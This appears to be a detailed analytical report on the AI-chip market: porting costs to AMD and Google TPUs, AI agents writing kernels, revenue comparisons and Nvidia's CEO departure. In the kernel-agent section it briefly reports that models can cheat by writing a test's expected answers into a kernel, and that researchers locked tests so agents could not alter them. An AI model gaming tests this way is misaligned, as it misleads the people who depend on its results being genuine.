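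Some models are a poor fit for TPUs whatever the software. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that attention divides its work into parts called heads. If a head is 128 numbers wide, the attention calculation can use at most half of an Ironwood TPU's 256-wide grid. At 64, the width in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it can use only a quarter. A model that fits the grid takes weeks to prepare, but one that doesn't needs new kernels just to match a GPU.

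Optimizing the code for the new chips can make training much faster. Training FLUX, an image-generating model, took 11.49 seconds per step when Basile and colleagues first ran it on Google's TPUs. After they changed how the chips shared the work, added custom kernels and compiled the whole model, each step took 2.78 seconds. A company that only changed the device name would have trained at about a quarter of that speed.

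Even Google and its partners needed hundreds of engineering hours to prepare the largest Qwen3.5 model for inference on Ironwood, Google's TPU. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that after this work, at 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on Ironwood. That is 19% less than on Nvidia's B200 (22.2 cents) and 34% less than on its B300 (27.6 cents). The comparison relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of the chips' costs. Nvidia's GPUs still led when they used four-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process natively.

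The best chip also depends on the workload. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared several accelerators for inference and found that Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300 and Google's TPU were all among the best options for high total output. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip was better for small batches.

### Can AI agents do the porting?

AI coding agents can now write many kernels that used to require a specialist, but they need documentation and a way to test their work. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers and colleagues, describes a set of 50 tasks for the TPU v6e. In each task, the model gets a working JAX program and must write a faster kernel in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels. When Gemini 3 Flash could test and revise its kernels but didn't have the selected TPU documentation, only 5.8% of its attempts were correct. With the documentation, 37.3% were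 correct, and it solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once.

On eight tasks with existing expert-written kernels, the best agent beat XLA's standard output by a factor of 1.60, while the experts beat it by a factor of 2.08.

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 50 tasks. With 100 attempts at each task but no feedback, it solved only 10. When agents could compile, test and measure their kernels, five parallel runs solved all 50 between them. The kernels were 1.62 times as fast as XLA's on average, though 16 brought no improvement.

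The published results for AMD are weaker, partly because they come from older models. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) asked models to turn PyTorch operations into HIP kernels. Of GPT-5's kernels, 75.5% compiled, but only 24.0% gave correct answers. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on AMD examples got 34.0% right. GPT-5 did far better at improving existing HIP kernels, getting 87% right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so current models would probably do much better.

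AI agents have had more success writing kernels for Nvidia's chips. *LLM4LLM* (2026) listed several systems that produced correct kernels for 96% to 100% of the tasks in a common test on Nvidia's A100 and H100. The tests on AMD's and Google's chips used different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the models were also trained on far more CUDA code. Tschand and colleagues wrote that Pallas appears orders of magnitude less often in training data. Nvidia's long lead in software therefore helps even when an AI writes the code.

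A company also has to check that an agent hasn't cheated. *LLM4LLM* warned that models can write a test's expected answers into a kernel instead of code that does the calculation. Wang and colleagues fixed their tests before the agents started work, so the agents couldn't change them.

AMD now promotes this kind of automation to customers. In August 2026 it released ROCm 10 and the general-availability version of ROCm.AI, a set of tools that includes optimization agents, according to StorageReview's *AMD ROCm 10 Arrives With ROCm.AI GA*. Such tools should make porting cheaper, but the studies tested separate kernels rather than a live service, so they don't show how much an agent would cut a company's total bill.

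### Why training is harder to move, and API customers needn't move at all

Thousands of companies may run the same open model, so one group can port it to other chips for all of them. But a company training a new model often has its own design, data pipeline and kernels, and has to port them itself.

Training also uses more of the software, including the code that adjusts the parameters and saves progress. Small numerical errors can build up during training and spoil the model. PyTorch normally does matrix multiplication in full 32-bit precision on Nvidia's GPUs, while TorchTPU rounds the inputs to 16 bits. Developers can get close to full precision on a TPU, but this takes about six times as much matrix arithmetic. The difference in precision matters little for inference on models that already use 16 or fewer bits.

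Another obstacle affects reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Developers often run the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model on the same chips. Only one program can use a TPU at a time, so this setup requires extra work with TorchTPU.

Large-scale training on TPUs is still practical. Basile and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 8,192 Ironwood chips. In a smaller test on 64 chips, their PyTorch version was only 6% slower than Google's established JAX version. AMD's *ROCm-LLMExt 26.02 release notes* list several popular training tools that the company maintains versions of for its GPUs, but customers may have to wait for these versions to catch up with the originals.

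A company that pays for a model through an API, a connection to a provider's service, doesn't have to change its code when the provider switches chips. If the support assistant used Anthropic's Claude, for example, Anthropic could move Claude from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs. The company might notice a difference in speed, but it would save money only if Anthropic lowered its prices.

### When do the savings cover the cost?

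Suppose two companies each spend $3 million on porting, then run their old and new chips side by side for one month. In this example, the new chips cost 25% less for the same work, a saving within the range that Ibarra and colleagues estimated for TPUs.

| | Spends $20 million a year | Spends $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Porting | $3 million | $3 million |
| New chips during the month of overlap | $1.25 million | $125,000 |
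| Total to recover | $4.25 million | $3.125 million |
| Saving per month afterward | $417,000 | $41,700 |
| Break-even, counted from the start of the overlap | About 11 months | Over 6 years |

The larger company recovers its money within a year, while the smaller one would probably need to replace its chips before it broke even. The difference comes from porting, which costs the same whether the finished software runs on ten chips or ten thousand. The overlap delays both companies by four months because its cost grows with fleet size. On these assumptions, a company would have to spend about $7.2 million a year to break even within two years.

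This helps explain why OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the first to make large commitments to AMD. They also employ engineers who can write kernels, and they can negotiate better prices than smaller buyers.

The result is very sensitive to lost performance. If the new chips reached only 80% of the expected speed, the saving would shrink from 25% to about 6%, and the larger company would need 3.7 years to break even. If the engineers maintaining the new software cost $500,000 a year, the smaller company would never recover its investment.

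Many small companies, though, would spend far less than $3 million on porting. One that runs an unmodified open model might only need to install the ROCm version of vLLM and test it. If porting cost $300,000, the smaller company in the example would also break even in about 11 months.

Better shared software would help small companies more than a slightly faster chip. Renting the new chips by the hour for trials would also help, as would clear lists of which models already run well on them. A cloud provider could port the software once and spread the cost across its customers.

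### Nvidia's case for staying

Nvidia's software runs in every major cloud, so a customer can change cloud providers without changing chips. TPUs are still hard to find outside Google's cloud. AMD's GPUs are available from more providers than TPUs but fewer than Nvidia's GPUs.

New models also tend to work on Nvidia's chips first. Ibarra and colleagues found that the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, focused on Nvidia when preparing for a model's release, and that support for AMD was "passable".

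Nvidia can also argue that CUDA programmers are easier to hire. At an AMD event in July, covered in SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), the analyst Sarbjeet Johal said AMD couldn't match 18 years of Nvidia's libraries in a year or two. Another analyst, Bob O'Donnell, thought that AI code translation and Triton were already making CUDA less of a barrier. The agent studies give O'Donnell some support, but engineers still have to diagnose slowdowns in running services, and more of them have done that on Nvidia's chips.

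Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has argued that Nvidia's advantage "was never really about CUDA". In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said that DeepSeek had shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the model runs poorly on TPUs. Developers would have to start designing models with other chips in mind, because translating the code wouldn't solve that problem.

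Resale value matters to companies that own their chips. Old Nvidia GPUs have more buyers than rival chips because more companies can use them. Suppose hardware is a company's only cost, and Nvidia's chips resell for 20% of their original price while a rival's resell for 10%. A 25% saving on the purchase price would shrink to about 16% after resale. These percentages are also illustrative, and a general slump in demand for AI computing could lower the resale value of all chips. Companies that rent chips don't face this risk directly, though the owner may charge them for it.

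A company that adds AMD or Google as a second supplier can keep these advantages for the work it leaves on Nvidia's chips, but it has to maintain two versions of its software and test every new model on both.

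## How large are AMD's and Google's gains next to Nvidia's sales?

AMD's data-center revenue nearly doubled in the past year, but it shrank slightly relative to Nvidia's, which more than doubled from a base about 12 times as large. In the latest quarter, AMD grew faster than Nvidia, but Nvidia added ten times as much revenue. Google's gains are harder to measure because its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish its income from TPUs.

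### The latest results side by side

| | Nvidia data center | AMD data center | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | To October 25, 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | To September 30, 2026 |
| Revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Growth over a year | 110% | 97% | 103% |
| Dollars added over a year | $56.4 billion | $4.2 billion | About $15.5 billion |
| Also includes | Networking equipment, general-purpose processors | Ordinary server processors | Software, storage, rented Nvidia GPUs |

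Nvidia's figures come from Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026), AMD's from Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026), and Google's from Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026).

AMD's data-center revenue was about 8.5% of Nvidia's in the autumn of 2025 and 7.9% a year later. The latter figure was up from 7.6% one quarter earlier, but a single quarter's rise isn't much of a trend.

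Nvidia's total revenue rose by $19.6 billion in one quarter, from $96.2 billion to $115.8 billion. That increase was 2.3 times AMD's data-center revenue. Vera Rubin alone brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

Growth rates can be misleading when companies differ so much in size. If AMD's data-center revenue doubled again, to $17.1 billion a quarter, Nvidia could add the same amount by growing 8%. If both happened, AMD's share of their combined data-center revenue would rise from 7.4% to 12.8%. AMD could therefore win many customers in a year when Nvidia set sales records. But if AMD doubled every year while Nvidia grew by 75% a year, AMD would need about 19 years to catch up.

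The forecasts for the next quarter are more encouraging for AMD. It expects companywide revenue of about $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Data Center Revenue Rises 97% Amid Nvidia CEO Succession Speculation* (2026), which would be an increase of $3.6 billion, or 27%. Nvidia expects $130 billion, an increase of 12%, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes that the forecast quarter includes an extra week. Nvidia's revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, which would add about $4.9 billion over a normal 13-week quarter, about $1.3 billion more than AMD's increase.

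However, Nvidia may be forecasting cautiously. It had predicted $108 billion for the October quarter and took in 7% more. If it beat its new forecast by the same margin, the increase over 13 weeks would be nearly $14 billion. AMD also beat the top of its forecast range last quarter, so its increase might also be larger than forecast.

Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027. Kerravala noted that its previous forecast was 70%. AMD expects growth of more than 80% in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If both forecasts are right, AMD's total revenue will hardly gain on Nvidia's. AMD's AI chip sales could still gain, because the company expects the PC market to shrink while its data-center business grows.

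Nvidia's sales are still far larger than AMD's. Over the last three quarters of each company's current year, using forecasts for the final quarter, Nvidia will take in about $342 billion and AMD about $42 billion. Growth of 75% would add $257 billion to Nvidia's total, while growth of 80% would add $34 billion to AMD's.

### How much of AMD's growth comes from AI chips?

AMD doesn't publish separate revenue for its Instinct GPUs. Its data-center segment also includes Epyc, its general-purpose server processors, whose sales seem to have grown faster than the GPUs'. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that server sales to both cloud companies and enterprises had more than doubled. Since the segment grew by 97%, the rest of it, which is mostly GPUs, must have grown by less.

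The size of AMD's GPU business depends on how much of its data-center segment comes from server processors. If server processors made up half of the segment a year ago and have since grown by 110%, the other half would have grown by about 84%, to $4 billion. Nvidia's data-center business would then be 27 times as large as AMD's GPU business, compared with about 13 times as large as the whole segment.

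Many of the processors are used for AI. Su said that cloud providers were adding Epyc processors to run AI agents, which need ordinary computing for tasks such as searching files and running programs. But the AI model behind an agent can run on any company's chips. OpenAI, for instance, has chosen Epyc processors to manage its first custom AI chips. AMD can profit from such sales without taking a GPU order from Nvidia.

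AMD's quarter also ended too early to show how well its newest AI chip is selling. AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter, and Su expected deliveries of Helios racks to increase substantially in the following one. She discussed roughly three gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. At roughly $20 billion per gigawatt of Helios racks, those would be worth about $60 billion, making AMD a much bigger supplier of AI chips but still a small one next to Nvidia.

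Revenue figures leave out a cost of these sales, the share warrants AMD owes customers. AMD recorded a $1.1 billion change in the warrants' value for the quarter, equal to about an eighth of its data-center revenue. The amount depends on AMD's share price, so it isn't a simple discount on the chips delivered that quarter.

### What Alphabet discloses about TPUs

Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, told analysts in October that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth, but he gave no dollar figure. He said that growth was very strong without those sales, and that Google Cloud Platform, which rents out computing and storage, provided the vast majority of revenue.

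Google seems to report TPU income in two ways. It records a system sale when a customer buys TPUs to run in its own building, but it counts rental income as part of Google Cloud Platform's revenue, along with income from databases, storage and rented Nvidia GPUs. A figure for system sales alone would therefore leave out rentals, which make up most of the older TPU business.

Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by about $15.5 billion in a year. Even if TPUs had supplied all of that, the increase would be only 28% of the growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue. That is a rough upper limit, and the real proportion must be much lower, given Kurian's remarks about the rest of the business. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributed Google Cloud's growth to strong business demand for AI infrastructure and other AI products.

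Alphabet also reports an order backlog, the value of contracts for services it has yet to deliver. Google Cloud's backlog was more than $500 billion in July (财联社, *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？*, 2026). In October, *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) put it at 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, which would be a little over $500 billion.

That is about four years of Google Cloud's revenue at its current rate. Some of the largest contracts involve TPUs, but the total covers all kinds of cloud services, and customers will pay it over several years, so comparing it with Nvidia's revenue for one quarter would greatly exaggerate Google's position.

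The number of TPU customers is also imprecise. Kurian counted more than 100 "significant" ones in late October. Less than two weeks later, Vahdat put the number at nearly 100. Neither count measures how much each customer buys, and Anthropic alone probably uses more TPUs than dozens of the others combined.

Revenue figures also leave out the TPUs that Google uses itself. A TPU that runs Gemini or Search brings in no chip revenue, but without it Google might have bought a GPU from Nvidia. Google had therefore been limiting Nvidia's sales for years before it began offering TPUs more widely.

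### Why market-share estimates differ

An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose that in one year:

- Nvidia sells 6 million chips at $30,000 each, and each has a computing speed of 10.
- AMD sells 1 million chips at $20,000 each, with a speed of 8.
- Google makes 3 million TPUs with a speed of 5. It keeps 2 million and earns $15,000 from each of the others.

| What the estimate counts | Nvidia | AMD | Google |
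|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Chips supplied to other companies | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Computing power of all chips | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Revenue | 84% | 9% | 7% |

Nvidia's share ranges from 60% to 84% depending on how it is measured. Google's share varies most because Google keeps most of its chips and earns less from each one it supplies.

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's chips providing much of the rest. The estimate includes chips that companies made for themselves. Epoch uses financial results, company statements and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each company has shipped, then converts them into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip.

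Hindustan Times' estimate that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power uses the same measure as Epoch's and nearly matches its result. Epoch is probably the source, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence. Epoch also relies on the chips' rated arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how fast they generate text because that usually depends more on memory.

A market-research estimate for 2025 gives Nvidia a 54.2% market share and AMD 10.0%, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. But in the autumn quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data-center business took in about $51 billion and AMD's about $4.3 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1, even with AMD's server processors included. So the estimate can't be a straightforward comparison of data-center revenue. It may be based on units sold or cover a wider range of chips.

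This figure estimates one year's market, while Epoch counts the chips already in existence, so the two don't show that Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 54%. Showing that AMD or Google is gaining requires applying the same method at two different dates. The revenue comparison does this for AMD and shows a small loss over the year, followed by a small gain in the latest quarter.

### Why AMD can gain an order without Nvidia losing one

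Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on the same two scarce supplies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and their processors can't be used without both. TSMC makes the processors and then packages them, joining each one to stacks of HBM on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC's version of this process is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The HBM comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

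Nvidia has reserved the most. In mid-2025, the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would account for about 60% of demand for CoWoS in 2026, compared with 15% for Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, and 11% for AMD. Those shares may have changed since, but Nvidia's spending plans have grown. Producing what it sold in the October quarter cost Nvidia about $29 billion. At that rate, its $390 billion of commitments to suppliers would last more than three years, though they will run out sooner if sales keep growing quickly.

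Nvidia has also announced plans with several manufacturers, including the packaging companies Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries, to increase capacity. When an analyst asked Su whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, she said AMD was working with its suppliers to get enough wafers, packaging and memory, but didn't say how much more it could sell.

A memory shortage is a problem for AMD because two of its MI455X chips use as much HBM as three of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The cheaper MI450X would let AMD make more chips with the same amount of memory.

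When Nvidia is sold out, its rivals can win orders without reducing Nvidia's sales. Suppose a cloud company wants 120,000 Nvidia GPUs and Nvidia can deliver only 100,000 this year. The company buys AMD chips for the remaining work. AMD gains a large customer, and Nvidia still sells every GPU it can make.

Nvidia could lose sales later. The cloud company now has engineers who know AMD's software, so it may buy fewer Nvidia GPUs when they become easier to get. AMD and Google can also limit how many chips Nvidia can make by reserving packaging and memory first. Su's and Kurian's new customers would matter much more to Nvidia if it had chips it couldn't sell.

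One sign that this could happen is Huang's reported remark that big cloud providers' plans had left Nvidia with too many wafers and too much memory on order. But in November Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast, which suggests that other customers have more than made up for any missing orders.

The first customers for AMD's new Helios racks also kept expanding their use of Nvidia's products. AMD named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as running work on Helios, and all five also appear in Nvidia's quarterly announcement. Microsoft and Oracle had installed Vera Rubin racks, Meta planned to use more of them, Anthropic was getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, and OpenAI was building with Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

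### A few buyers matter most

If AMD and Google are taking business from Nvidia, the loss should show up first among the hyperscalers, which can afford to use several kinds of chip and often design their own. Nvidia's sales to them are still growing quickly, but much more slowly than its sales to other data-center customers. secwatch.observer put hyperscale revenue at $60.1 billion in the October quarter. Revenue from all other data-center customers was $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier. Together with the growth of the whole data-center business, these figures imply that hyperscale revenue rose by about 71% and that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-center sales fell from about 69% to 56%.

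This would happen if hyperscalers were giving more of their spending to AMD, Google and their own chips, but also if neoclouds were simply growing faster, partly with Nvidia's financial help. Some hyperscalers also rent computing from neoclouds, so Nvidia may record a sale to a neocloud when a hyperscaler uses the chips.

EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reported that one unnamed company provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 26. That is about $15.4 billion, more than AMD's total revenue in either of its last two quarters. Over the first half of Nvidia's fiscal year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue, a total of 44%.

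A direct customer is the company that pays Nvidia, which may not be the one that uses the chips. It can be a manufacturer that builds servers for several cloud companies, so these percentages don't show exactly how much Microsoft or Meta buys. Still, it is clear from them that most businesses account for little of the total.

If 1,000 ordinary companies each spent $2 million a year on Nvidia's chips and all switched to AMD, Nvidia would lose $500 million a quarter, less than 0.5% of its data-center revenue. If the customer behind that $15.4 billion moved a tenth of its spending, Nvidia would lose three times as much. An article could therefore truthfully report that hundreds of companies had switched even if Nvidia's sales had barely changed.

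Nvidia doesn't report sales to ordinary enterprises separately. The $47.5 billion category also includes sales to industrial companies and neoclouds, and neoclouds probably account for a large part of it.

### The price of keeping a customer

A buyer can also benefit from a rival's chips without using any. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on the cost of its Nvidia chips before installing any of Google's TPUs. It argued that Nvidia had offered to invest in OpenAI because Google's chips gave OpenAI a credible alternative. That way, Nvidia could give an important customer some of its money back without lowering official prices.

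In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang had said that Nvidia's part of a one-gigawatt data center was worth about $35 billion, so $10 billion would cover about 29% of it.

Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares in return, so this saving would be a true discount only to the extent that Nvidia paid more than the shares were worth. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead of following the original plan. SemiAnalysis also inferred the motive from the terms of the deal, and Nvidia had other reasons to invest, including helping a large customer afford more chips.

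Still, the effect could be large even if the 30% is too high. A customer spending $15.4 billion a quarter would save $1.5 billion a quarter from a 10% price cut. AMD and Google would gain no revenue from it. Nvidia would supply as many chips as before and keep its share of units and computing power, but it would earn less from each chip.

Ordinary price cuts would lower Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. That margin was about 75% in the October quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier, so there is no sign yet of widespread discounts. An investment in a customer, however, wouldn't lower the margin.

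Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. On $130 billion of revenue, that would reduce its gross profit by more than $4 billion. Competition may not be the cause of the lower margin, because memory has become much more expensive and Shilov linked a change in Nvidia's pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 to rising costs. The case that AMD and Google were forcing Nvidia to charge less would be stronger if margins kept falling after memory prices eased.

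## Did Huang's exit cause customers to switch?

Huang's exit didn't cause the large deals that AMD and Google had won by mid-November 2026, because customers made them before he left. His exit may have made some undecided buyers more willing to add a second supplier. But he was gone for only 11 days, and large buyers usually take months to choose and order new chips, so any effect would be hard to see yet.

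### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The exit moved buyers | Customers with little earlier interest in AMD or Google start talks after November 12. Some cancel or postpone Nvidia orders, and the trend weakens once Huang is back. |
| An existing shift continued | Similar customers sign similar deals at about the same pace before and after the exit. |
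| Nvidia couldn't supply enough chips | Buyers take every Nvidia chip they can get and buy rival chips as well. |
| New chips from AMD and Google drew buyers | Deals follow launches and tests, and are mostly for work that the new chips do well. |

The second explanation describes a trend but not its cause. Shortages and better chips could both drive the trend, so the main question is whether Huang's exit also contributed.

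In the 13 months before Huang resigned, customers signed or reportedly planned at least seven large deals with AMD or Google, about one every eight weeks. In the three weeks afterward, the comparable news was of Meta negotiating two more TPU rentals. These are too few deals to show whether the pace changed, but there is no obvious break in November.

The shortage explanation fits the evidence well. On the November 17 earnings call, which 东方财富网 published in Chinese, Kress said that every hyperscaler and neocloud Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia capacity. The rental price of a B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Some customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, two generations older than Vera Rubin, were paying up to twice the original price. Owners could hardly charge that much if customers had plenty of alternatives. But most of these increases probably came before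 the exit, so they help explain the earlier deals but don't show what effect the exit had.

New products explain some deals better than others. Microsoft placed its order in the same month that AMD launched Helios, but OpenAI and Meta committed to AMD's chips months before the launch. A customer that buys based on a supplier's plans has more reason to care who runs the company.

The dates don't establish whether buyers after November 12 were responding to Huang's exit or to new products. Google had announced two new TPU systems three days earlier, and AMD published its claim of a 30% lead over Vera Rubin on the day Huang resigned. The technology analyst Patience (2026), in *No Leather Jacket Required*, also noted that in the same week the US government restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies and neoclouds were finding it harder to raise money.

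### How the exit could have affected orders

On the day of the resignation, Patience wrote that very little would change for customers in the short term, because demand didn't depend on who was chief executive and Nvidia had planned its products years ahead. But he thought a finance chief couldn't easily take over Huang's other roles as chief strategist, dealmaker and main contact with Washington and Beijing. Parekh credited Huang with securing much of the world's memory and chip supply by dealing directly with other chief executives.

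Nvidia's existing supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so it wouldn't have lost that supply immediately. Open negotiations were more vulnerable, especially those over financing. A neocloud that lost Nvidia's backing might have to cancel its order because it could no longer borrow the money, and it might not be able to afford AMD's chips either. The exit could therefore have reduced Nvidia's sales without AMD or Google gaining a customer.

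### How long a chip purchase takes

A large buyer first tests the chips on its own models, which may mean porting software. It then negotiates the price, delivery dates and financing, and finds a building with enough power. The supplier also has to make the chips before the buyer can install them. Suppliers don't publish a standard schedule, but some known deals give a rough idea of how long this takes.

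| Deal | Start | Next step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Google | Reported talks, November 2025 | Reported rental contract, April 2026 | About 5 months |
| Meta and AMD | Agreement, February 2026 | First deliveries due, second half of 2026 | 5 to 10 months |
| OpenAI and AMD | Agreement, October 2025 | First deliveries due, second half of 2026 | 9 to 14 months |
| Blackstone and Google | Venture announced, May 2026 | 500 megawatts due, 2027 | 8 to 19 months |

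These are very large deals, and two of them involved chips that AMD hadn't launched yet. A company that wants a few servers of an existing model can move faster, and one that rents by the hour can start a trial the same day if a cloud company has chips available.

Huang resigned on a Thursday, and The Information's article was online by the following Tuesday. Customers therefore had at most three full working days to react before it appeared. In that time a buyer could have:

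- asked AMD or Google for a price, or booked a trial
- rented a few AMD GPUs for testing
- delayed signing a new Nvidia order
- signed a rival's contract that was already close to completion.

A buyer that started looking only after Huang's exit would hardly have had time to test a new chip, arrange financing and order thousands of them. Even a contract signed on November 16 would mainly be evidence that the buyer had been negotiating before the exit, although the resignation might have settled a close decision.

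A customer could have delayed an Nvidia order quickly, but it risked losing its place to one that was ready to take the chips. According to the 东方财富网 account, Nvidia charges all customers on the same basis and gives priority to those whose sites and funding are ready.

### Nvidia's results came too early

Nvidia's record quarter ended on October 25, before customers had heard of the scandal, so it can't show whether the exit had any effect. According to Patience, The New York Times published its first story about a week after Nvidia's Berlin conference of October 21 and 22.

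The forecasts are more useful because Kress had five days to hear from customers before giving them. Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), but she raised it. That makes widespread immediate cancellations unlikely, though she had a strong interest in sounding confident.

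Lost orders might not reduce Nvidia's sales for a long time. In March, Huang predicted that Nvidia would have a $1 trillion backlog by the end of the year (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*). If he was right, the backlog would equal nearly two years of revenue at the $130 billion Nvidia expects this quarter. A customer that canceled in November might not have been due to receive its chips until 2028, and if another customer took them, Nvidia's revenue wouldn't fall.

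### What the share prices show

AMD's shares rose 13.26% on November 9, three days before the resignation became public. Investorideas Newswire's *AI Stock AMD* (2026) credited an upgrade by the investment bank Oppenheimer. StockStory's *Why AMD (AMD) stock is up today* (2026) added two other reasons, Google's choice of AMD processors for the TPU 8tx and a rebound in technology shares after a severe fall the week before. The rise was large even for AMD but not extraordinary, since the shares had also risen 11.3% three days earlier and had moved by more than 5% on roughly one trading day in five over the past year.

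The timing doesn't rule out the scandal as a cause. Nvidia's board had opened its investigation on Sunday, November 8, so Monday was the first chance to trade on that news. That morning, Nvidia was down about 5% while Amazon, Meta and Tesla were up. AMD was up 11.7%, compared with 7.3% for Micron, which makes memory and doesn't compete with Nvidia's GPUs. If Micron's rise roughly reflects the general rebound in chip stocks, about four percentage points of AMD's rise need another explanation. The upgrade and the Google news could explain some or all of that difference, and so could hopes that AMD would take Nvidia's customers.

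Shares in AMD, Intel and Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, rose on November 12 as investors predicted that Nvidia's customers would look for other suppliers. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortutay and Huamani that buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". He also expected the rivals to gain less value than Nvidia lost. If investors had thought that orders would simply move to the rivals, the two amounts should have been closer, though rivals may earn less profit on the same sales. Some of Nvidia's fall therefore probably reflected other fears, such as the investigation or weaker spending on AI.

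Much of the reaction came before Huang left. *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares were already sinking and that analysts had downgraded the stock. The research firm Bernstein halved its price target to $200, and its analyst Stacy Rasgon said, "Jensen is Nvidia." The shares then rose more than 4% in late trading on November 17, after the board's chair said Huang wouldn't return. Investors seem to have cared more about Nvidia's strong forecast than about getting him back.

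A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose they see a 5% chance that a rival's business will triple in value and a 95% chance that its value won't change. The shares should then rise by 10%. By a rough calculation, AMD's rise on November 9 added about $95 billion to its market value, which is seven times its revenue in the latest quarter and more than any single order placed that week could have justified.

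Investors can still be right about what customers will do, and some probably talk to buyers. But they also trade on what they think other investors will believe, so a rise in share price isn't evidence that a customer has placed a new order, though it is a reason to look for one.

### What research on departing chief executives found

*Till Death Do Us Part* (DeStefano, Ito and colleagues, 2023), the study closest to Nvidia's situation, examined Japanese companies whose chief executive, aged under 70, died suddenly or left because of illness. Such departures are useful to study because they are usually unrelated to the company's performance, whereas boards often replace a chief executive when business is bad. The study matched 89 affected companies with similar ones that had kept their chief executives.

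Within a year, the affected companies had added and dropped about a third more suppliers than the comparison group, but they had not gained or lost significantly more customers. Their sales were 0.3% lower after one year, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, and about 5% lower after five years. Both differences could be due to chance.

This is some evidence that customers don't usually leave a supplier because its chief executive has gone. But the average company had only about 365 employees, and the data recorded which companies traded, not how much they bought. A customer would not count as lost if it gave AMD a fifth of its spending but kept buying from Nvidia, as most of Nvidia's large customers have done.

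A change of chief executive at the customer appears to matter more than one at the supplier. Intintoli, Serfling and Shaikh (2017), in *CEO Turnovers and Disruptions in Customer–Supplier Relationships*, found that suppliers lost substantial sales when a major customer replaced its chief executive, largely because the successor sold off parts of the business. A conference paper, *Customer CEO Turnover and Supply Chain Contract Renegotiations*, found that a supplier's sales to such a customer fell by 10% relative to suppliers whose customers had kept their chief executives. On this evidence, a new chief executive at Microsoft or Meta might be a bigger risk to Nvidia's sales than a new one at Nvidia.

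Scandals can affect customers even when the executive stays. In *The consequences of managerial indiscretions*, Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018) studied 219 incidents in which executives were accused of behavior unrelated to their companies' business, including dishonesty, violence and sexual misconduct. In Walkling's summary of the research (2017), companies lost 4.1% of their market value on average when the accused was the chief executive. They also won significantly fewer new major customers and joint-venture partners.

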